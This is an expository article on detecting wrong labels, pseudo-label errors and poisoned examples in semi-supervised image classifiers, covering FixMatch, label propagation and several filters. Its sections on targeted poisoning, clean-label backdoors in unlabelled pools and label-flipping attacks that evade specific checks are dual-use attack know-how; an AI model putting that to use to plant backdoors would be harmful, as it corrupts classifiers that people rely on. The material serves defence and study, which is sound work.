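# Filtering noisy and poisoned training data in semi-supervised classifiers

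## How a semi-supervised classifier learns, and how bad data enters

Semi-supervised learning trains a classifier, a program that sorts inputs such as photographs into a fixed list of classes, on a small labelled set and a large unlabelled pool. The labels in the labelled set come from outside the model, usually from people. The pool is sometimes a thousand times larger. This approach is useful when raw examples are cheap but labels are expensive. A hospital, for example, already has its scans but has to pay a doctor to decide what each one shows.

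Builders commonly fill the unlabelled pool by scraping the internet, and they rarely look through the result. Carlini (2021), in *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning*, explains that human review would take the effort that the method exists to save. He cites an image classifier trained on a billion Instagram pictures. Some pictures in any such pool will show the wrong thing, and an attacker can add others on purpose, since anyone can upload to the internet. Filtering is the attempt to find these examples, along with mistakes in the labelled set, and to remove or correct them. What a filter should look for depends on how the classifier uses each example.

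### The training loop

Most current methods share one loop. The model guesses a label for an unlabelled example and then trains on that guess, the pseudo-label, as though a person had supplied it. Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues (2020), in *FixMatch*, gave the loop in what is probably its plainest form. Each training step of their method takes 64 labelled images and 448 unlabelled ones and adjusts the model to reduce

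total loss = supervised loss + λ × pseudo-label loss.

A loss measures how far the model's predictions lie from the labels. λ sets the weight of the pool relative to the labelled set, and FixMatch uses λ = 1. The supervised loss is cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the supplied label, averaged over the 64 images. It is zero when the model is certain of the supplied label and grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

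An unlabelled image *u* goes through more steps. FixMatch first alters it lightly, mirroring it half the time and shifting it by up to 12.5% in each direction, and reads off the model's probability for every class. If the highest of these reaches 0.95, that class, *c*, becomes the pseudo-label. If none does, the image sits out this step and may return later. FixMatch then makes a heavily altered copy of the same image, with random distortions and a blanked-out patch, and trains the model to predict *c* for the copy:

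pseudo-label loss for *u* = −log *p*(*c* | heavily altered *u*) if *p*(*c* | lightly altered *u*) ≥ 0.95, and 0 otherwise.

The average includes all 448 images, even those counted as zero. The pool therefore contributes little at the start, when few of the model's predictions are confident, and more as its confidence grows.

Suppose the model gives "horse" a probability of 0.97 on the light copy of a picture but only 0.40 on the heavy copy. The loss is −ln 0.40, or about 0.92, and the next update pushes the model towards "horse" for that picture and similar ones. If the animal is actually a deer, the loss and the update are the same, so the model is pushed towards the wrong label.

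FixMatch depends heavily on the mismatch between the light and the heavy copy. When Sohn and colleagues also used heavy alteration for the guess, training diverged. When they used light alteration for both copies, accuracy peaked at 45% and then fell to 12%. With a light copy for the guess and a heavy copy for training, FixMatch reached 94.93% accuracy from 250 labels and 88.61% from 40 on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. An older form of pseudo-labelling without the paired copies got about half of the test images wrong with 250 labels.

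Later methods mostly change the rule for which pseudo-labels count. FlexMatch gives each class its own threshold, FreeMatch adapts the threshold to the state of the model, and SoftMatch keeps every example but gives the doubtful ones less weight. *Rescuing Discarded Boundary Samples in Semi-Supervised Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared FixMatch with four successors under the same setup. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, with 100 labels, FixMatch had an error rate of 53.19% and FreeMatch 38.08%. On TissueMNIST, a set of microscope images, also with 100 labels, FixMatch had the lowest error of the five at 55.14%, though the differences were small relative to the variation between runs. FixMatch is still the pseudo-labelling step in *Label-Efficient Dataset Pruning via Semi-Supervised Pseudo-Labeling* (2026), and according to *JEPAMatch* (2026), methods derived from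 it have achieved the best results in image classification.

The bigger change is that builders now usually start from a foundation model, a network already trained on millions of images or more, whereas Sohn and colleagues trained their networks from scratch. *Erasing the Bias* (2024) reports that fine-tuning a foundation model does far better than training from scratch. It may also make the pool less useful. In *Revisiting Semi-Supervised Learning in the Era of Foundation Models* (2025), Zhang, Mai and colleagues fine-tuned two foundation models on six image datasets chosen to be hard for them, and found that training on the labelled set alone often did as well as using the whole pool with FixMatch, FlexMatch, SoftMatch or FineSSL. They suspect that noisy pseudo-labels make the network lose some of what it had already learned. They still use the pool, but have several differently tuned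 foundation models produce the pseudo-labels jointly. *Enhancing Semi-supervised Learning with Zero-shot Pseudolabels* (2025) also takes pseudo-labels from a foundation model.

Anyone building on a foundation model should probably compare semi-supervised training with training on the labelled data alone before designing a filter, since a classifier trained only on labelled data cannot learn from anything planted in the unlabelled pool. If adding the pool does help, the classifier is still training on guessed labels, whichever model produces them.

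### Label propagation

Another family of methods derives pseudo-labels from the similarities between examples rather than from the classifier's own class predictions. The network represents each example as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and examples with similar embeddings are linked as neighbours in a graph. Each labelled point passes its label to its neighbours, which pass it to theirs, until the class scores settle. Zhou, Bousquet and colleagues (2003) proposed an influential version in *Learning with Local and Global Consistency*. Its final scores balance giving neighbouring points similar scores against keeping labelled points close to their original labels.

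Iscen, Tolias and colleagues (2019), in *Label Propagation for Deep Semi-supervised Learning*, combine label propagation with a deep network. They train the network on the labelled set, compute embeddings for all the data, link each example to its nearest neighbours with stronger links for closer matches, and let the labels spread. Each unlabelled example takes the class with the highest score as its pseudo-label. The network then trains for one pass over all the data, which changes the embeddings, so the graph has to be rebuilt. In that pass, an example that received an even mixture of classes gets a weight near zero, and one that received a single class gets a weight of one. Examples from small classes also get more weight than examples from large ones.

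The effect of a wrong label depends a good deal on whether propagation can change it. The procedure in *Self-supervised Semi-supervised Learning for Data Labeling and Quality Evaluation* (2021) resets every trusted label to its original value after each round, so a wrong one keeps influencing its neighbours throughout the process. The version by Zhou and colleagues lets the scores of labelled points change, and *An Overview of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (2020) recommends this for noisy labels because correct neighbours can then outweigh a mistake. Iscen and colleagues build on Zhou's version, but their loss still trains the network on each supplied label, unchanged and at full certainty, so the network can reintroduce a mistake that propagation had corrected.

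### Why one error becomes many

FixMatch and label propagation rest on the same premise, the cluster assumption: points in one dense cluster share a label. Azizyan, Singh and Wasserman (2013), in *Density-Sensitive Semisupervised Inference*, state it exactly. They measure the distance between two points along the cheapest path that joins them, where each small step costs its length times exp(−α*p*), and *p* is the density of the data at that spot. Travel through crowded regions is cheap and travel through empty ones is not. Writing *D* for this distance and *f* for the quantity to predict (for two classes, the probability of one of them), the assumption is that

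|*f*(*x*₁) − *f*(*x*₂)| ≤ *L* × *D*(*x*₁, *x*₂)

for some constant *L*. With α = 0, *D* is ordinary distance and the pool has nothing to add about the labels. With a large α, two points at opposite ends of a long dense cluster count as close, so *f* can hardly differ between them.

The pool helps to the extent that this link between density and labels holds. Azizyan and colleagues prove that for certain tightly concentrated distributions, a semi-supervised method beats every method that uses only the labelled set, but they note that the advantage disappears when the data are spread smoothly. Their theory also assumes that the pool comes from the same distribution as the labelled set, which may well be false for a scraped pool even without an attacker.

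Label propagation applies the cluster assumption explicitly, passing labels along links between examples. FixMatch never compares one image with another, yet labels spread through its pool in much the same way. In Carlini's explanation, the model first learns the labelled examples. Small changes to an input usually change a network's output only slightly, and training on altered copies strengthens this tendency, so unlabelled examples close to a labelled one soon get the same label with high confidence. Once the model is confident enough in their labels, it trains on them as if they were labelled, and the label spreads to their neighbours. A handful of labels can eventually cover tens of thousands of images.

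This process never tests whether a label is true. A wrong label spreads through its cluster in the same way as a right one, and each example that receives it becomes further evidence for it. Jiang and colleagues use the established term, confirmation bias, for the way wrong pseudo-labels reinforce the mistakes of the model that made them. The danger is greatest early in training, when the model has learned least, because all later training builds on its predictions. *JEPAMatch* adds that large classes tend to dominate the learning, and that wrong pseudo-labels make the imbalance worse.

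Mistakes in the labelled set spread the furthest. In the run with 40 labels on CIFAR-10, there is one label for every 1,250 or so training images, and a single wrong label is a quarter of the labels for its class. Sohn and colleagues trained FixMatch with just one labelled image per class and varied how typical those images were. Median accuracy was 78% with the most typical images and 65% with images from the middle of the range. With outliers, training failed and accuracy was 10%, no better than guessing among ten classes. The labels were correct in every case. A wrong label could plausibly do as much harm as an outlier, at least when labels are this scarce.

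Gaps between clusters normally limit the damage, because a label can't easily spread from one cluster to another when few examples lie between them. An attacker who can add examples to the pool can try to remove this protection by filling the gap.

### The kinds of bad data

Bad training examples differ in how they arise and where they enter, and both affect which filter might find them.

| Kind | Accident or design | Where it enters |
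|---|---|---|
| Wrong supplied label | Usually accident; design if an attacker controls the labelling | Labelled set |
| Wrong pseudo-label | Accident, unless poison provokes it | Unlabelled pool, during training |
| Example of another class | Accident of collection | Unlabelled pool |
| Generated example | Usually accident of scraping, sometimes design | Unlabelled pool |
| Targeted poison | Design | Mostly the unlabelled pool |
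| Backdoor poison | Design | Mostly the unlabelled pool |

Wrong supplied labels come from tired, hurried or underqualified annotators, and from ambiguous examples. Because the labelled set is small, someone can in principle check all of it. Unlike wrong supplied labels, wrong pseudo-labels can't be found by inspecting the data before training, because they arise during the training loop. They may also change from one step to the next.

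Uncurated pools normally contain examples of other classes. The STL-10 benchmark deliberately includes them to be realistic. It has 5,000 labelled images in ten classes and 100,000 unlabelled images, some of which belong to none of the ten. A standard classifier cannot answer "none of these" because its probabilities must add up to one over its classes. An image from outside those classes therefore either stays below the threshold or enters training with a wrong label. Generated examples, which are images or texts produced by a generative model, pose a less clear-cut problem. A generated image may show the right kind of object and receive a sensible pseudo-label, but still differ from real photographs in ways that the classifier learns.

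Poison is a training example that someone has planted or altered to change what the model learns. In targeted poisoning, the attacker wants the model to misclassify one chosen input. Carlini frames this as a game in which the attacker picks an input and a wrong label for it, adds examples amounting to less than 1% of the pool, and wins if the trained model gives the input that label. A backdoor is broader because it applies to any input that carries a certain pattern, called the trigger. *The Perils of Learning From Unlabeled Data* (Shejwalkar, Lyu and Houmansadr, 2022) defines it by two goals, which are that the model assigns inputs with the trigger to the attacker's chosen class and labels inputs without it correctly. Attackers can also poison indiscriminately to lower overall accuracy, but ordinary testing reveals that damage, whereas targeted poison and backdoors leave nearly all of the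 classifier's behaviour intact.

An attacker who poisons the unlabelled pool cannot assign labels. This hinders older backdoor attacks, which put the trigger on images of various classes and label all of them as the target class. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that such mislabelled images are easy to remove from a small labelled set. Their own attack adds the trigger to unlabelled images that do belong to the target class. Once the model labels these images correctly, it learns to associate the trigger with the class. Because every pseudo-label involved is correct, a search for wrong labels would not find the poisoned images.

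### Filters and how to measure them

A filter scores each training example, applies a cut-off to the score, and acts on the examples that fall on the wrong side. It may remove them, relabel them, give them less weight, or send them to a person for review. FixMatch already contains a simple filter, which leaves an example out of the current step if the model's highest class probability is below 0.95. Iscen and colleagues use certainty weights for a similar purpose, with a sliding scale instead of a cut-off.

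The score a filter uses limits what it can find. Low confidence is a reasonable sign of a wrong pseudo-label, although *LLM-Guided Co-Training for Text Classification* (2025) warns that a single model judging its own pseudo-labels can give high weight to wrong ones, especially early in training. Confidence is close to useless for detecting an image that carries a trigger but belongs to its true class, because the model can classify it correctly with high confidence. Other filters score an example by how densely other examples surround it in embedding space, but they also miss some kinds of bad data.

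Three measures describe how well a filter sorts the data. The share of bad examples caught is the fraction of bad examples that the filter flags. The share of clean examples lost is the fraction of clean examples that it flags. Precision is the fraction of flagged examples that are bad. Precision can be poor even when the other two measures are excellent, because bad examples are usually rare. Suppose a pool of 50,000 images contains 100 poisoned ones, and a filter catches 90 of them but also flags 1% of the clean images, which is 499. It has flagged 589 images, and its precision is about 15%. Removing 499 clean images does little harm to a pool of this size, but if a person reviews the flagged images instead, they have to look through 589 to find 90. In a labelled set of 40, losing even a few clean examples would hurt.

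Clean accuracy and attack success rate measure how the trained classifier performs. Clean accuracy is its accuracy on test inputs that nobody has tampered with. For a backdoor, attack success rate is the share of test inputs stamped with the trigger that the classifier puts in the attacker's target class, counting only inputs from other classes. For targeted poisoning, each attempt concerns a single input and either works or fails, so the rate is the share of attempts that work, and estimating it takes many separate training runs. Both attack success rates can be above zero without poisoning, because some of an unpoisoned classifier's mistakes will happen to favour the attacker.

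Clean accuracy cannot substitute for attack success rate, because a backdoor that meets both of its goals leaves clean accuracy unchanged. A builder who checks only clean accuracy will miss the backdoor. Measuring attack success rate requires the trigger, and outside an experiment the attacker may be the only one who has it.

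## Finding wrong labels in the small labelled set

With 40 labels on CIFAR-10, each class has only four, so one wrong label makes up a quarter of its class. With 50,000 labels, thousands of correct ones in the same class outweigh it. A wrong label is also harder to find in a small set, because it stands out when similar examples carry a different label, and among 40 there may be no similar labelled examples. *A Unified Framework for Data Poisoning Attack to Graph-based Semi-supervised Learning* (2019) reports that label propagation resisted altered labels better when it started with more labels, because the unaltered ones could still supply the right information.

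### What wrong labels cost

Afonso and Berton (2020), in *Analysis of label noise in graph-based semi-supervised learning*, measured how much wrong labels reduce accuracy on four two-class datasets of 1,500 examples each. They labelled between 1% and 10% of the examples, switched a fixed share of those labels to the other class, and repeated each setting with 20 random draws. The table gives the accuracy of Zhou and colleagues' propagation method, Local and Global Consistency, on Digit1, which contains artificial images of the digit 1 at different tilts.

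| Labels | No wrong labels | 10% wrong | 20% wrong | 35% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 96.4% | 94.4% | 91.6% | 79.7% |
| 75 | 95.3% | 92.5% | 88.5% | 77.1% |
| About 38 | 93.3% | 89.6% | 83.4% | 70.1% |
| 15 | 90.3% | 83.5% | 79.6% | 67.5% |

When a fifth of the labels are wrong, accuracy falls by about 5 percentage points with 150 labels and by more than 10 with 15. Digit1 is also an easy case because its data suit label propagation. On COIL2, which contains photographs of 24 objects sorted into two classes, the same method reached only 66.4% with 15 correct labels, where guessing would give 50%. COIL2 has many small clusters, and with so few labels, some clusters get none or only one, which may be wrong.

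The results in the table use α = 0.9. α, which ranges between 0 and 1, controls how much an example's final score depends on its neighbours rather than on its own supplied label. On Digit1 with 150 labels and 20% noise, lowering α to 0.1, which keeps the scores close to the supplied labels, reduces accuracy from 91.6% to 81.4%. With clean labels, the two settings differ by only about one point, so a high α seems a low-risk precaution on data of this kind.

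Another method in the study, Laplacian Eigenmaps, did even better on Digit1, scoring 86.8% with 15 labels and 20% noise. It allows only predictions that vary smoothly over the graph, which comes close to a majority vote within each cluster. It was barely better than guessing on COIL2 with 15 labels. Neither method identifies the wrong labels, and Afonso and Berton conclude that identifying them gets much harder when there are very few labels.

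### The leave-one-out filter

In a second paper, *Identifying noisy labels with a transductive semi-supervised leave-one-out filter* (2020), Afonso and Berton turn Local and Global Consistency into a filter. They use the fact that its final scores are a weighted sum of the supplied labels:

*F* = *PY*, where *P* = (1 − α)(*I* − α*S*)⁻¹.

*Y* has a row for each example and a column for each class, with a 1 for the supplied label and 0 elsewhere. *F* has the same layout and holds the final scores. *P*ᵢⱼ is the influence of example *j* on example *i*. *I* is the identity matrix, and *S* holds the similarities between linked examples, each divided by the square root of the product of the two examples' total similarities. The inverse (*I* − α*S*)⁻¹ equals *I* + α*S* + α²*S*² + …, so influence travels along every path through the graph and shrinks by a factor of α with each link.

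An example also influences itself, both directly and along paths that lead back to it. This self-influence, *P*ᵢᵢ, can hide a wrong label, because the label supports itself. The filter removes it and looks at what remains:

1. Link every example, labelled or not, to its 15 nearest neighbours, with weights that shrink as distance grows.
2. Compute *P* for pairs of labelled examples. For 40 labels this is a 40 × 40 table, however large the pool.
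3. Set every *P*ᵢᵢ to zero.
4. Compute *F* = *PY* and divide each row by its sum, so that the scores for each example add up to one.
5. For each labelled example, subtract 1 from its score for the supplied class. The result, *Q*, is 0 if the other labels fully agree with the supplied one and −1 if they give it no support.
6. Flag the label with the lowest *Q*, suggest the class with the highest score in its place, and subtract the flagged label's influence from *F*. Then rescale the rows and repeat from step 5.

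If no other label can reach an example through the graph, its row contains only zeros and the filter leaves its label alone.

In a small example, four equally similar points have labels A, A, A and B, and α = 0.5. Each point has three equal links, so *S* is 1/3 everywhere off the diagonal, and *P* is 4/7 on the diagonal and 1/7 elsewhere. In ordinary propagation, the fourth point scores 4/7 for B and 3/7 for A, so it keeps the label B although its three neighbours are all labelled A. With the diagonal of *P* set to zero, it scores 3/7 for A and 0 for B. Dividing by the row sum turns these into 1 and 0, so its *Q* is −1. The other three points each score 2/7 for A and 1/7 for B, which become 2/3 and 1/3, so their *Q* is −1/3. The filter flags the fourth label and suggests A. After it subtracts that label's influence, the other three points score only for A and their *Q* rises to 0.

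The paper includes the factor 1 − α in *P* in one place and omits it in another. Without the factor, the entries in this example would be 8/7 and 2/7. This difference doesn't affect the filter, because dividing each row by its sum cancels any common factor. Without that division, the filter could wrongly flag a remote example as mislabelled because little influence reaches it.

### How well the filter works

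Afonso and Berton first tested the filter on three small two-class datasets, each with 150 labels, 30 of them deliberately wrong. At an average precision of 80%, the filter caught 88.5% of the wrong labels on Digit1, 72.3% on USPS, a set of handwritten digits, and 48.5% on COIL2. An older filter that needs a table of the influences between all examples did about as well on USPS and COIL2 but caught only 64% on Digit1.

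They also tested ISOLET, a set of recordings of people saying the letters of the alphabet, with 1,040 labels for 26 classes. With 40% of the labels wrong, filtering and correcting raised the share of right labels from 60% to 88%. Accuracy on the unlabelled recordings rose much less, from 79.3% to 80.1%. Most of the wrong labels apparently did little harm to propagation even without filtering, since each class had about 40 labels. With 60% of the labels wrong, accuracy rose more, from 70.7% to 74.4%.

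The ISOLET figures are a best case, because the filter was given the number of labels to remove. In *Optimizing Diffusion Rate and Label Reliability in a Graph-Based Semi-supervised Classifier* (2022), Afonso and Berton call the need for this number the filter's major drawback. Removing too few labels usually still gave better results than no filtering, while removing too many could do more damage. They had suggested that builders without a clean validation set stop at a cautious threshold such as *Q* = −0.8, which flags a label only if the other labels give its class less than a fifth of the total score.

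Their 2022 method gives each label a weight of zero or more instead of using the count. It adjusts the weights until the weighted labels predict one another as well as possible, again without letting any label influence its own prediction. On MNIST, a set of 70,000 images of handwritten digits, with 100 labels of which 30% were wrong, the method raised accuracy on the unlabelled images from 74.6% to 84.5%. With no wrong labels, it lowered accuracy slightly, from 93.1% to 92.7%. On ISOLET, it gave no clear gain in accuracy until 60% of the labels were wrong.

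A set of 40 labels for ten classes is smaller than any in these filter experiments, and the formula gives reason for caution. If a class has only one label, no other label can support it, so its *Q* is −1 whether it is right or wrong, as long as at least one other label can reach it. If a class has two labels and one is wrong, the right one has no support either. Each class therefore needs at least two right labels before the filter can separate right labels from wrong ones, and probably more in practice, since two examples of the same class may lie far apart. Afonso and Berton also drew the wrong labels at random, whereas real annotators tend to confuse similar classes, which may also overlap in the graph.

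### Neighbour voting and confident learning

Neighbour voting is simpler. In *Detecting Corrupted Labels Without Training a Model to Predict*, Zhu, Dong and Liu (2021) treat the labels of an example and its *k* nearest neighbours as repeated observations of one true class, and flag the example if its own label differs from the most common one. They compute distances between embeddings from a network that was not trained on these labels, because a network trained on wrong labels can memorise them. The method assumes that an example and its neighbours nearly always belong to the same true class.

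Zhu and colleagues also rank examples by how well the vote supports the supplied label. They divide the label's share of the votes by the Euclidean length of the whole vote vector, because the raw share can make a right label look worse than a wrong one. Suppose one example has a wrong label with 40% of the votes and the true class has 60%, while another has a right label with 34% and two rivals have 33% each. The wrong label has the higher raw share, but after the division it scores 0.55 and the right label scores 0.59. To decide how many labels to flag in each class, they estimate the error rate from the data, which requires many examples per class.

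Neighbour voting also needs enough labelled examples. Suppose there are two classes, a fifth of the labels are wrong at random, and all the voters truly belong to one class. A vote of three labels is then wrong about 10% of the time, and a vote of eleven about 1% of the time. But with 40 labels, four per class, a vote of eleven has to include at least seven examples of other classes, so the builder is limited to votes of about three. Errors that occur close together make the vote less reliable, since they can outnumber the correct labels in their area. *The Resistance to Label Noise in K-NN and DNN Depends on its Concentration* (2018) finds that the resistance of neighbour voting to label noise depends on how concentrated the errors are.

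The method in *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) starts from a classifier's predicted probabilities for examples it was not trained on. If it had trained on an example, it might just repeat the label it had learned. Northcutt and colleagues get these held-out probabilities by cross-validation. They split the data into parts, train on all but one, predict the remaining part, and repeat until every part has been predicted. According to *Making Binary Classification from Multiple Unlabeled Datasets Almost Free of Supervision* (2023), they used four parts.

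Each class *j* then gets a threshold, which is the average probability of *j* among the examples labelled *j*. For each example, the method finds the classes whose thresholds it reaches and picks the most probable of them. If that class is *j* but the label is *i*, the method counts the example as a *j* mislabelled *i*. For instance, suppose photographs labelled "deer" have an average probability of 0.6 for deer, and those labelled "horse" have an average of 0.8 for horse. A photograph labelled "horse", with 0.65 for deer and 0.30 for horse, counts as a deer mislabelled as a horse. Separate thresholds help keep the method from assigning too many examples to a class about which the model is generally overconfident. The method uses the counts to estimate how often each class is mistaken for each other class, and uses these estimates to decide which examples to remove. It assumes that the chance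 of a mistake depends only on an example's true class.

When 40 labelled examples from ten classes are split into four parts, each classifier trains on 30 examples, about three per class. Each threshold is an average of four probabilities, one of which may come from a mislabelled example. The table of mistakes has 100 entries, all estimated from the same 40 examples. Northcutt and colleagues set no minimum, but dozens of labels per class seem a more sensible starting point. A small classifier on top of a foundation model's embeddings would need fewer labels than a network trained from scratch.

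For very small labelled sets, the leave-one-out filter has an advantage over both methods because it uses the unlabelled pool. Two labelled examples that are far apart may still influence each other through a chain of unlabelled ones, which a vote among labelled examples doesn't take into account. The advantage depends on a sound pool, since an attacker who plants examples there can create misleading chains.

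*A Data-Centric Framework for Detecting and Correcting Corrupted Labels* (2026) combines a vote among neighbouring examples with a classifier. The method first accepts the labels that agree with those of their neighbours and trains a classifier on them. It then uses the classifier to check the remaining labels, adds those that pass to the clean set, and repeats. It replaces labels that never pass with the most probable class. With few labels, the first round is the weak point, because every later round builds on the labels accepted by the vote.

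### When an attacker chose the wrong labels

An attacker who controls the labelling can plant a backdoor in a classifier, not just lower its accuracy. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, studied an attack called FLIP, which does this by changing only labels. On CIFAR-10, it changes 1,500 of the 50,000 training labels. A network trained on the result classified 99.7% of truck images carrying the trigger as "deer".

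Dey and Islam applied the same check to different embeddings. For each example, the check computes the share of its 20 nearest neighbours that have a different label. They measured its performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen altered label scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, where 0.5 is chance. For an attack that relabels dogs as cats, the AUROC was 0.546 with embeddings from the network trained on the altered labels and 0.967 with embeddings from DINOv2, a public foundation model trained without those labels. It was 0.995 when the first network was trained on clean labels instead, so the poor result came from fitting the altered labels, not from the type of network. For the same reason, it makes sense to build the leave-one-out filter's graph from embeddings trained without the suspect labels.

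The check that worked best in ordinary use compares each image with the average embedding of every class and flags it if another class fits better than its labelled one. For trucks and deer, it removed 2,981 images, and attack success fell from 99.7% to 0.2% after retraining. SPECTRE, an established defence that searches the poisoned network's embeddings, removed 10,000 images and reduced attack success to 1.0%. For dogs and cats, attack success was still 24.3% with the class-average check and 51.3% with SPECTRE. Some of this is ordinary confusion, since a network trained on clean labels also classifies 6.1% of these dogs as cats.

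Dey and Islam judge each check by retraining the classifier because the ranking scores favoured the less effective check. For dogs and cats, confident learning had a higher AUROC than the class-average check, 0.959 against 0.951. When both removed the same number of images, the retrained network had an attack success rate of 67.3% after confident learning and 25.7% after the class-average check. AUROC measures the whole ranking, but a filter removes only the top few per cent, where a method can do badly even if it ranks most of the data well.

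An attacker who knows which check is in use can choose label changes that evade it. When Dey and Islam chose changes that would score low on the class-average check, it caught 1.4% of them, while the neighbour check caught 58.5% of the same changes. But switching to the neighbour check did not clearly reduce attack success in retraining tests against this attacker. Attack success was 24.2% with the class-average check and 22.2% with the neighbour check, a difference too small to be conclusive with three runs each.

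All these experiments used supervised training on 50,000 labels, and DINOv2 probably represents images like those in CIFAR-10 well. In a set of 40 labels, four per class, one wrong label makes up a quarter of its class average, so the class-average check would be much weaker. The case for retraining may even be stronger with few labels, because a ranking score computed from one or two wrong labels means little.

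Some recent work tries to guarantee that a few altered labels cannot change a prediction, without finding those labels. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024) computes an exact guarantee for sufficiently wide networks. The computation grows with the number of labels, so the method suits small labelled sets. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) puts the method's limit at 100 to 200 labels and offers a guarantee that scales to larger sets. Another approach splits the labels among several classifiers that vote, so that one changed label affects only one vote. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026), this approach learns its embeddings from the unlabelled data and assumes that data is trustworthy, which may not be true of a scraped pool. Splitting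 40 labels among five classifiers would also leave each with only eight labels for ten classes.

### Removing, correcting or rechecking

An example can go into the unlabelled pool after its suspect label is removed, but some of the removed labels will be correct. At a precision of 80%, two of every ten are. Correct labels on unusual examples are the most likely to be removed, because fewer of their neighbours share the label.

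Automatic correction keeps the number of labels constant and works well if the suggested class is right. But it can also replace a correct label with a wrong one, which is then used in training as if it were certain. Correction therefore needs stronger evidence than removal, and that evidence is rarely available with 40 labels.

A second annotator can recheck the whole set, preferably without seeing the original labels. At a minute per image, 40 labels take 40 minutes, and even if the images are scans that need a specialist, rechecking so few is affordable. A filter adds little here beyond flagging the labels that deserve a longer look.

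With several hundred labels, the order of checking starts to matter, and the most influential labels are worth checking early, along with the most suspicious. Franci, Cordy and colleagues (2020) rank labelled examples by how strongly they determine the labels of unlabelled ones in *Influence-Driven Data Poisoning in Graph-Based Semi-Supervised Classifiers*. They designed the ranking for an attacker who wants to do the most damage with a few changes, but a defender can also use it to choose which labels to check first. In their tests on two-class problems, correcting the most influential third of the altered labels halved the effect of the attack. Using the same effort to label additional examples helped much less.

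If two annotators still disagree about an example, it is probably better to move it to the unlabelled pool and label a more typical example of the same class. Sohn and colleagues' experiments with one label per class suggest that replacing it may help even if the original label was right.

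## Filtering the labels the model guesses for itself

A person can recheck 40 supplied labels in under an hour, but can't recheck pseudo-labels by hand because they keep changing during training. A filter for pseudo-labels therefore has to run inside the training loop, and it usually has to rely on the predictions of the same model whose mistakes it is supposed to catch.

### Confirmation bias

Training on a pseudo-label raises the model's confidence in that label, whether or not the label is correct. With the cross-entropy loss, the slope of the loss with respect to the model's raw score for the pseudo-labelled class *c* is *p*(*c*) − 1, where *p*(*c*) is the probability the model gives to *c*. This slope is negative until *p*(*c*) reaches 1, so every update on the example pushes the score for *c* up. If the model labels a deer "horse" with a probability of 0.96, training on that label pushes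 the probability towards 1, and a confidence filter becomes even less likely to reject the example.

Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, measured this drift. At each pass over the data, they computed how far the model's predictions on the images it got wrong were from an even spread over the classes. For ten classes, their measure is 2.30 when the model has no preference and 4.15 when it gives one class a probability of 0.91 and the others 0.01 each. With plain pseudo-labelling, which trained on every guess, this measure rose steeply during training.

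Two remedies reduced the model's bias towards its own guesses without filtering any of them out. The first, mixup, trains the network on blends of two images, with their labels blended in the same proportions, which discourages extreme confidence. The second puts at least 16 labelled images in every batch of 100. With 500 labels on CIFAR-10, a random batch contains only about one labelled image, so the guessed labels far outnumber the supplied ones. In that setting, plain pseudo-labelling had an error rate of 52.4%, which mixup alone reduced to 32.1% and both remedies together reduced to 13.7%. With 4,000 labels, the error rate fell only from 11.4% to 6.9%, since there was less bias to remove.

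The remedies were not reliable on every network. With 500 labels, one common architecture still had an error rate of 29.5% until Arazo and colleagues added more random disturbances during training. FixMatch already includes 64 labelled images in each step, so a labelled set of 40 goes through the model more than once per step. This keeps all the supplied labels in constant use, including any that are wrong.

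### A fixed confidence threshold

The most common filter is a fixed threshold τ on the model's highest class probability, such as the 0.95 used in FixMatch. More examples reach the threshold as training goes on, so Sohn and colleagues suggest that the filter moves the model from easy examples to harder ones without any extra work.

The threshold limits the share of wrong labels only if the model is calibrated, meaning that predictions with a probability of 0.95 are right 95% of the time. A calibrated model with τ = 0.95 would pass at most 5% wrong labels on average. But deep networks tend to be overconfident, as *Barely-Supervised Learning* (2021) points out. A survey, *Self-Training* (2022), adds that a small labelled set can bias the confidence score. A very high threshold then relies too heavily on a poor measure. In image segmentation, where the model labels every pixel, *When Confidence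 Fails* (2025) found that threshold methods passed many more wrong labels as the labelled set shrank.

The numbers in the following table are invented. They show a strict and a loose threshold applied to a pool of 10,000 images at two points in training.

| Stage | Threshold | Kept | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.95 | 300 | 30 | 10% |
| Early | 0.70 | 2,500 | 875 | 35% |
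| Late | 0.95 | 8,000 | 160 | 2% |
| Late | 0.70 | 9,300 | 440 | 4.7% |

The early model is overconfident, since 10% of the labels it assigns with confidence above 0.95 are wrong. Loosening the threshold at that stage adds 2,200 images, of which 845 (38%) have wrong labels. Loosening it late in training adds 1,300 images, of which 280 (22%) have wrong labels, even though the overall share of wrong labels looks harmless by then.

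Strict thresholds have done well on CIFAR-10. On one split with 250 labels, Sohn and colleagues got their lowest error rate at 0.95. Raising the threshold to 0.97 or 0.99 made little difference, while low thresholds reduced accuracy by more than 1.5 percentage points. The team concluded that the quality of pseudo-labels matters more than their number. But *You can't handle the (dirty) truth* (2024) found on synthetic data that a middle setting with a confidence threshold of 0.8 beat both a stricter and a looser one. The middle setting also gave more accurate pseudo-labels than the strict one, possibly because a model that trains on too few examples makes worse guesses later. The best value depends on the task. Users of FixMatch have lowered it to 0.7 for ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, and *SemiScope* (2026), which deals with security data, searches for a value between 0.5 and 0.99.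 With two classes, a threshold of 0.5 removes nothing, because one of the two probabilities is always at least that high.

A strict threshold tends to reject examples near class boundaries. Jiang and colleagues examined a FixMatch model halfway through training on CIFAR-100 with 200 labels. For each image, they divided the distance to the average embedding of its true class by the distance to the nearest other class average. A ratio near 1 means the image lies near a class boundary. The mean ratio was 0.57 for accepted images and 1.01 for rejected ones. The model therefore gets little training near those boundaries.

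In tests with FlexMatch, lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.90 raised accuracy on the boundary images only from 33.3% to 34.2% and slightly reduced accuracy overall. Jiang and colleagues instead train a small second network that proposes corrected labels for the rejected examples and estimates which of them would be useful. To train it, they make a trial update with the corrected labels and check whether the classifier's loss falls on the labelled set and on confidently pseudo-labelled examples. Their method raised accuracy on the boundary images to 46.1%.

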